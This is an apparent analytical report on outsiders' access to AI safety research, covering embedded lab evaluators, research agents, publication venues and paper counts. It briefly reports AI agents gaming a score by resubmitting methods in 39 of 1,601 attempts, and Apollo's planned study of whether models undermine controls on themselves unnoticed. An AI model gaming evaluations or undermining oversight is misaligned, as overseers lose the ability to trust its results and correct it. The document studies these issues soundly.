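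Companies have acted on only part of the 2024 proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, asked companies to accept standard reports of flaws from anyone and to protect the people who send them. The big labs don't appear to have adopted a common safe harbour. Without one, careful outsiders have to read each company's terms and may avoid the most useful tests.

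### Evaluators inside the labs

The biggest change in access in 2026 affected a handful of organisations. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on site. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the investigation was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

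The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they wrote, edited and redacted the report. This is good evidence that depending on a company for access can influence a critic even when the company has no veto.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" too. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication,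 according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

For one evaluator, Anthropic has since done much of what it promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings.

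Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic says the extra control over newcomers helps it build a working relationship with them while they learn how its models operate. That is reasonable for a short trial, but a new evaluator who finds something embarrassing needs Anthropic's permission to publish it while the company is deciding whether to give the evaluator more access.

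OpenAI named four evaluators in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the announced terms for both companies:

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can study | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what internal risk teams can see | No approval needed, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
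| Faculty at Anthropic | Early stage, with less access than METR | More limited rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate test of its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected alignment evaluations, over six weeks | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
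| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo wants to know whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Its team of six will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens inside OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Few outsiders have been able to investigate all four questions using one company's models.

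Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is unusually clear about the limits of its access to OpenAI's models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce's team is due to begin in early December, without payment from OpenAI. It will study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. Transluce plans to report every request for more access and whether OpenAI agreed. Any company could easily adopt this practice, and it would help readers tell whether an evaluator found no problem or wasn't allowed to look.

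### Is this the access they promised?

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. That seems right. The evaluators will see material that outsiders have rarely seen, but each will see only a selected part of the company.

Contact with employees is a particular weakness. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.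 Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, which matters when the evaluator has a few weeks to investigate a company with years of records.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

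Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but the firings could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI is right.

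The independence of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, from Anthropic is open to question. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But the two companies already had other business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it still has a reason to keep an important partner happy.

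These arrangements change little directly for most outsiders. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. If all seven arrangements in the table involved six people, they would include 42 people, less than 4% of the 1,100 in the 2025 headcount. The companies also choose the evaluators. An independent researcher may benefit from better public reports, but she can't use them to test an idea the evaluators didn't think of.

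### Security and scrutiny

The case for restricting access is strongest where a leak could cause lasting harm. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards, and the developer could never get the copy back. A version of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons is dangerous even if its weights stay secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors.

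Even modest access can create a security risk. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, discussed attacks that steal part of a commercial language model through its public interface. One such attack relied on token probabilities, so companies have a reason to limit access to them. But this also makes rare failures harder to measure. A company could instead give the probabilities to researchers who have passed an identity check.

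Anthropic also wants to protect commercially sensitive information, such as details of compute and training. This interest is legitimate but much weaker as a safety argument. A detail can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. For example, if a training reward taught a model to deceive people, a report that omitted the reward would leave out the cause. When a company redacts its own report, readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or a competitor.

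Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that evaluation results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. Even an evaluator with full access could miss a serious problem. This is a reason to have many people test models in different ways rather than rely on a few approved teams.

A sensible policy would match the restriction to the harm. Labs could keep the weights secret and let vetted researchers examine activations on the labs' own machines. They could limit models without safeguards to a few secure teams, while giving ordinary researchers a safe harbour and more technical information about released models. When redactions are disputed, someone independent of the lab should read the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than having only OpenAI's executives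 read them. But a government institute would be more independent, because the foundation has a stake in OpenAI.

### A yearly table of access

To see whether access is improving, someone could record every year what different researchers can do with the strongest closed models. Here is a rough version for late 2026:

| | Ordinary use | Probabilities and fine-tuning | Activations | Weights | Training data and checkpoints | Unreleased models |
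|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Yes | Some models | Rare or none | Rare or none | Rare or none | Rare |
| University researchers | Yes | Some models | Rare or none | Rare or none | Rare or none | Rare |
| Safety organisations | Yes | Some models | By agreement | Rare or none | By agreement | By agreement |
| Government institutes | Yes | Some models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By agreement |
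| Lab employees | Yes | Yes | Some staff | Some staff | Some staff | Yes |

"By agreement" can mean that six people have access or six hundred, so a proper version of the table should also give the number of people with access, the number who asked, how long they waited and whether they could publish without approval. It should list elite universities separately, because a professor at Stanford may get a reply when a student elsewhere does not. Most entries in a second table for open-weight models would be "yes", with training data and checkpoints as the main exceptions.

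The dates would make the two tables comparable:

access lag = date outsiders can first do an experiment at a given level of capability − date lab staff could first do it

Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. Outsiders wait three months to test a model of that capability with prompts and seven months to study its activations. If the lab later keeps its models private for nine months, and open-weight models still match them four months after release, the wait to study activations rises to thirteen months. The open-weight lag does not show this increase because it is measured from release.

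## AI research assistants

AI models are tools for safety research as well as its subject. An AI agent can search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft a paper, work for which a newcomer used to need months of practice or several colleagues. Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents are already good at this work when a computer can score the results. They are much worse at deciding which experiments are worth running and whether the results answer the question.

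### Problems with a score

The best evidence for agents comes from Anthropic, which also sells the model they ran on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

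For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read and extend one another's code. On each test, the score was:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

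If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents found methods that improved results on all ten problems without a significant loss in the general abilities tested. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had not been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents scored about 150 methods per problem, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people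 to refine, not as a direct comparison.

One published comparison makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers 20%, but the 85% is what the agents' best methods achieved, while the 20% is the average for six researchers. Anthropic also writes that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

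Outsiders can use this approach too, because the code is public and each agent costs about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus GPU rental, so BlueDot's average grant would probably pay for a search on a small model. Newcomers may not need an expert to suggest where to start. In 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea, agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

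Experienced people still chose the problems, checked the tests and wrote the rules. They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. A newcomer who didn't know to check for this might have reported a lucky score as a discovery.

### Questions without a score

Much safety research has no score for AI agents to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work on this kind of research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

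Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two open-ended research questions. They took the questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The first paper, whose authors included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credits for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

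They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

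The agents failed because of poor judgement. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when those tests failed, and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget would not have helped.

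Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in similar ways. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. The agents worked almost alone, so the study doesn't show what a person and an agent could achieve together. An outsider with good judgement could have told the persona agent to keep exploring.

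### Two predictions

Optimists expect agents to give a lone researcher the labour of a team. A simple formula shows why she might gain more than someone at a lab:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

where s is the share of her time spent on work the agent can take over, and k is how many times faster the agent does it. Suppose she spends 80% of her time on code and experiments, while a lab researcher with engineers to help spends 40%. If an agent does this work ten times as fast, she becomes 3.6 times as fast overall and the lab researcher only 1.6 times. (All these numbers are invented.)

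Pessimists expect agents to help people more if they already have experience, money and early access to better models. Experience matters because speed is useful only if the results are sound. If the lone researcher accepts whatever the agent produces, and the share of her results that are sound falls from 70% to 30%, her sound output rises only 1.5-fold. The lab researcher, who still catches the errors, then gains slightly more than she does. The hiring managers MATS interviewed also expect automation to raise the standard that beginners must meet.

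Money matters most when an agent can keep trying until a score improves. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters. At $4 an hour each, the agents alone would cost about $8,000, which is more than BlueDot's average grant. A model of that size also needs much more computing power than the small models do.

Some experiments also require access to private models, which outsiders can't buy. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Only someone with access to Anthropic's private models could have run this experiment, which is probably the most important in the study because it tests whether a weaker model can help align a stronger one.

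### Who has gained so far

Almost all the available evidence comes from outside safety research. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent for a data-analysis task. Experts broke the task into parts, directed the agent and questioned its output, whereas novices pasted in the task and accepted the result. Expertise affected whether the work was valid and whether the person could defend it more than whether it looked finished. The study is small, but it supports the pessimists' main worry.

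People who write in a second language seem to have benefited more clearly. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. On arXiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more papers after they began using AI to write, compared with 24% more for authors with white-sounding names in English-speaking countries. The study covers papers up to June 2024 and excludes the core areas of AI.

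Both figures may be too high. Contaldi (2026) cites a critique by Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet of how the study dates each author's first use of AI. The study uses the first month in which software flags one of the author's abstracts. Someone who posts five papers in a month has five chances to be flagged, so a busy month can look like the start of AI use even if AI had no effect.

Other studies agree that AI has helped people write in English, but disagree about how much this matters. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, found that the variety of words used by native and non-native speakers has become more similar. But according to *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), Kwon and Yang (2025) found that native speakers in computer science still publish more than non-native speakers, despite the growth in papers after ChatGPT.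 Better English removes only one of a newcomer's disadvantages, and Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI might also replace some of the informal advice that well-connected researchers get from their peers, but they haven't tested this.

There is also some evidence that more people now work alone. Contaldi found that the number of single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period in 2026, while the number with several authors rose by 33%. In condensed matter physics, the increases were 71% and 13%. The shift began around when companies released models that could work autonomously for long periods, and it did not appear in experimental particle physics, where research needs large teams.

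This is what the optimists would expect, but the data don't record career stage, and Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, didn't analyse affiliations. The solo authors could be outsiders who no longer need a team or professors who no longer need students. Contaldi had an AI agent do the analysis and write the first draft in less than four hours, and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. That is a large gain, but he already knew what to ask. Looking up the affiliations and earlier papers of a few hundred solo authors would show how many of them are outsiders.

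### When polish is cheap

Agents can also make it harder for good newcomers to stand out. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. In October, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month. The limit may not reduce the total much, because Contaldi found that most of the growth in mathematics submissions came from more authors, not from a few people posting many papers.

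Much of the new text is partly machine-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that detection software flagged 2.7% of ordinary computer science papers from 2023 and 23.3% of those from 2025. NeurIPS checked the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 273 of them, the software found AI-generated text in every section it examined, though a machine did not necessarily write every word. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) found that papers that conferences did not accept typically looked more machine-written than accepted ones, although good research can also contain AI-written text.

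Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of submissions are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 63% chance of being good. If AI raises those shares to 90% and 80%, the chance falls to 33%, barely above the 30% for all submissions. Kusumegi and colleagues found an outright reversal, with complex writing linked to a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI use and a lower chance in papers with them. They warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on authors' pedigree and affiliation, which would cancel some of AI's benefit to outsiders.

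Reviewers are also using AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that software classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, another leading machine learning venue, as entirely AI-generated. An outsider whose paper gets a careless review has fewer colleagues who can vouch for it than an established researcher does.

Some organisations already screen contributors by their connections. According to ETV Bharat (2026), arXiv requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established researcher. Since May it has also threatened a one-year ban for authors who post AI-generated text without checking it. A banned author's later papers must first be accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The ban seems fair because it penalises carelessness, but the endorsement rule also burdens careful newcomers who know nobody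 in the field.

Figures from ICLR show both the appeal and the drawback of such filters. About 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author among the conference's reviewers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, so a paper from this group was about 38% as likely to be accepted as one with a reviewer among its authors. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, so the difference probably reflects weaker papers more than bias. But ICLR acknowledges that many papers in this group were excellent, and a rule that excluded the whole group would lose them.

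Fellowships have the same problem, and MATS's reviewers already marked down answers that looked machine-written. Testing whether applicants understand their work would be fairer. A programme could ask them to explain one result in a short interview, or give them an agent's flawed analysis and see whether they find the mistake. Both tests measure the judgement that agents lack, and neither requires a well-known referee.

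### An experiment to compare the predictions

A funder could find out who gains most by giving agent budgets to applicants at random. It would recruit outsiders and insiders with similar amounts of research experience, and give half of each group $3,000 to spend on agents. Everyone else would keep the ordinary AI tools they already use. After six months, judges who didn't know the authors' names would score each project for soundness and importance. Then:

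extra benefit to outsiders = (outsiders with budgets − outsiders without) − (insiders with budgets − insiders without)

The result would support the optimists if positive and the pessimists if negative. The funder should also publish the four averages so readers can compare the gains as ratios as well as differences.

The experiment would need about 500 people, 125 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation in the judges' scores. The budgets for 250 people would cost $750,000, about as much as 18 extra places at MATS, and participants' time and judging would add to that. Rejected fellowship applicants would be a natural group to recruit from.

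Matching people by experience isolates the effect of affiliation, but the pessimists also think that experience matters. The funder could test this by comparing the gains of beginners and experienced researchers among the outsiders. If a lab cooperated, another group could use its newest unreleased model, which would show how much early access helps. To test the effect on selection, a second panel could score the same projects with names and affiliations visible. If outsiders did worse with that panel, and the gap was wider for projects done with agent budgets, reviewers would be relying more on reputation when they suspected that an agent had done the work.

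## Who gets published and who gets cited

No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* notes, and the field has no leading journal. Researchers send their work to general machine learning conferences, post it on arXiv or write it up on an online forum, and many do more than one. Where an outsider publishes affects how much help she needs from people already in the field and who will read her work.

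### Where newcomers can publish

The most prestigious outlets are the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Anyone can submit a paper, and reviewers don't see the authors' names. Since 2019 these conferences have accepted 20% to 30% of submissions. That is higher than MATS's 5.7%, but a paper takes months to write, while a fellowship application can take an afternoon.

Not knowing how to write such a paper is a bigger obstacle. Students learn from their advisers which earlier methods to compare their own with and which objections reviewers will raise. According to Transformer, safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that they avoided these conferences because they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, were too busy, or already worked with everyone they wanted to reach. The last reason doesn't apply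 to newcomers, who don't yet work with the people they want to reach.

Workshops, which are small meetings on one subject usually held alongside a big conference, are an easier place to start. Their organisers accept shorter and less finished papers, and authors can generally submit an improved version to a main conference later. A workshop paper counts for less on a CV, but it gets a newcomer some reviews and a chance to meet people who work on the same problem.

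arXiv is faster than either, because authors post papers there without peer review. But arXiv now asks more first-time authors to find an endorser. Until 21 January 2026, an email address from a recognised university or research institute was enough. The change therefore mainly hurt students at ordinary universities. Independent researchers, who had no such address, already needed an endorser.

The endorser checks that the paper suits the subject area and that its author knows the basics of the field, but doesn't review the paper. To qualify, an endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years earlier. arXiv suggests that people seeking endorsement look up the papers they cite, where a link shows which authors can endorse, and write to one of them. One endorsement is enough for the whole subject area. This is a small favour to ask, but researchers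 have good reason to ignore such requests from strangers, some of whom send machine-written papers.

People with an established co-author may not have to ask for endorsement. According to *Math Endorsement*, a mathematics author can get it automatically with an institutional email address and a joint paper that a co-author has already posted. A doctoral student can meet both conditions if their supervisor posts their first joint paper, but someone who works alone can't meet the second, however good their paper is.

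arXiv has also restricted two kinds of paper that outsiders can write cheaply. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. The Decoder reports that AI tools had made such papers easy to mass-produce, and that many reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. Ordinary research papers are unaffected. The rule probably matters more in AI safety than in most of computer science, because a literature review or an argument about policy needs no GPUs and makes a natural first paper.

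arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI text is less of a risk for careful authors. CERN Courier (2026) reports that moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a stray comment from the model to the author.

The forum LessWrong has the fewest requirements for publishing. Anyone can open an account, although moderators look at new users' first posts. Readers vote on posts, and votes from users with a good record count for more. Many alignment researchers read it, so an unknown writer can get detailed comments from experts within days.

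Its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, is more selective. According to Transformer, writers become members by earning "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. This is fairer than a rule based on employers, since working at a lab can't substitute for good work. But members know whose work they are judging, and "trust" is a vaguer standard than a reviewer's score.

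Forum posts also reach few academics. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to dismiss its users as overconfident beginners. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. An outsider who posts only on a forum may therefore impress people at safety organisations but go unnoticed by professors. She can avoid this by publishing the same work as a paper, if she has the time.

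### What happens when reviewers see names

The best causal evidence on prestige in computer science comes from a 2017 conference on web search and data mining that accepted 15.6% of submissions. For *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin assigned each paper four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions.

Reviewers who could see authors' names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author compared with reviewers who couldn't. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who can't see the names has a 30% chance of recommending a top company's paper, a reviewer who can see them would have a 47% chance.

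Names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers bid for the ones they preferred. Those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers than those who couldn't, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. An outsider's paper was therefore more likely to go to a reviewer who hadn't bid for it.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), Stelmakh, Shah and Singh showed that the statistical test could report bias where none existed, for example if reviewers' scores were a noisy measure of quality. They also objected that the two groups bid under different conditions, so the same paper could get different kinds of reviewer in each group. The experiment is still much better evidence than a comparison of acceptance rates, because both groups reviewed the same papers.

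NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, which should remove most of this disadvantage. But authors often post their papers on arXiv first, and Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Reviewers are more likely to have seen a well-known lab's paper than an unknown researcher's, so the lab often loses its anonymity and can keep some of its advantage.

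### What labs let their staff publish

Lab researchers need their employer's permission to publish. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind became stricter from about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and some researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. A former researcher at the company said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

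This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company, but there is also some evidence that labs are publishing less. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding results from competitors, and that its work on Gemini has left less room for pure research. The decline was broad, so part of it could be due to a delay in adding recent papers to the database.

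An outsider doesn't need a lab's approval to publish unless she has a co-author who works there. Then she probably has to wait for the lab's review, even if she did most of the work.

Secrecy at the labs can also make the field look more open. Suppose outsiders write 30 of a field's 100 papers and labs write 40. If the labs then withhold ten of theirs, the outsiders' share rises from 30% to 33%, even though outsiders haven't written any more papers. A report on outsiders' share should therefore also give the number of papers.

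### Safety papers at the big conferences

The most complete count of published safety research comes from a public tracker that covers ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified all 55,794 accepted papers based on their titles and abstracts. Under a narrow definition much like Silva's, 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, counted as AI safety.

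| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, and most of that came from safety's larger share:

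growth in safety papers = growth in accepted papers × growth in safety's share

The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, and safety's share was 25 times as large. The tracker does not yet include NeurIPS 2026, which takes place late in the year, so the true growth will be higher.

Some of this growth reflects a change in what machine learning researchers study. In 2019 few people had a language model worth attacking or aligning, but now most of the field works on language models. Authors may also describe similar research in more safety-related words than they used to, and this shift would be hard to detect with a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts. Still, the rise from 48 papers in 2022 to 999 in part of 2026 is far too large to be explained by vocabulary alone.

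The new papers are mostly experiments on models. Of the total, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about training methods for alignment, 298 about adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) and 286 about red-teaming. Only 26 are about policy and governance and eight about strategy and forecasting. An outsider who works on those subjects will have to publish elsewhere, and the tracker won't count her papers.

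The counts for small subjects are much less reliable than the total. The tracker has 101 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined, while Silva found 28 in a set of similar size. The two projects cover different conferences and years, but much of the difference probably comes from how the language models classified borderline papers.

### Who wrote them

The tracker's makers also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list they had drawn up. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. Of about 2,300 papers whose text they could retrieve, roughly 600 had a confirmed link to a listed group.

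In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link (about 450 of 1,330), so the share still fell by about half in 2026. Missed links can't explain the drop, because the tracker's makers estimate that they overlooked about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

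The list of leading organisations depends on how the papers are counted:

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | |
| Mila | 46 | |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | | 74 |
| Anthropic | | 51 |

Blank cells are figures missing from the tracker's summary. Mila is a large AI institute in Montreal. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 papers but led only 42. Other organisations led the remaining 65, often with a DeepMind researcher as mentor or co-author. The tracker's counting rules favour nonprofits in the first column. MATS gets credit for leading a paper even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgements, whereas a company gets credit only if its own staff lead the paper.

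A fellowship open to anyone aged 18 or over leads more of these papers than any lab does, which is encouraging. But many of its fellows come from elite universities, and a mentor at a lab may have chosen the research question. The 48 papers show that the fellowship can lead to publication at a top conference, but not how many of the fellows were outsiders.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets credit in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in eight. Open Philanthropy also gave far more money than the other two. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, but many went to training, forum research and subjects outside AI, and grantees may forget to name a small funder. Counting conference papers is therefore a poor way to judge grants to individuals.

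### The missing count of outsiders

The tracker's makers conclude that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. This is probably right, but those researchers aren't necessarily outsiders. By the tracker's list, a Stanford professor with no safety grant counts as outside these organisations and a self-taught programmer at MATS as inside.

The tracker's results for 2026 are consistent with very different shares of papers led by outsiders. Suppose outsiders led 50 of the 150 papers with a link, mostly through fellowships. Their share of the total would be 73% if they led 650 of the other 804 papers, but 21% if they led only 150 of them.

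A count by institution would settle the question. The analyst would record every author's affiliation and sort the authors into frontier labs, elite universities, safety organisations, government institutes and everyone else. Besides the full and fractional shares, the result should include:

share without insiders = papers with no author at a frontier lab or elite university ÷ all papers

This measures what people can publish without a famous co-author. Counting the papers with an outsider as first author would also be useful, since the first author usually did most of the work.

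The early years have too few papers for precise estimates. Pooling 2019 to 2022 gives 114 papers, enough to estimate a share of about 50% to within nine percentage points, so only a large change would be detectable.

Nobody appears to have published such a count for safety papers, though it would be cheap to do. The tracker's code and data are public, and a BlueDot Rapid Grant helped pay for the tracker. At the invented token prices used for the compute examples, a language model could read 2,000 tokens from each of about 2,300 papers and list the affiliations for about $20. Checking a few hundred results by hand would take much longer than running the model.

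### Countries and universities

ETO, the observatory at Georgetown, has published data on where safety researchers work, using its much broader definition. It uses a model to search a huge collection of articles and includes only those with English titles or abstracts. The table compares three editions of ETO's data, from *The state of global AI safety research*, *Still a drop in the bucket* and the newest version of its research almanac. "Top-cited" means the most cited tenth of each year's articles.

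| Years covered | Articles | US share | China's share | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
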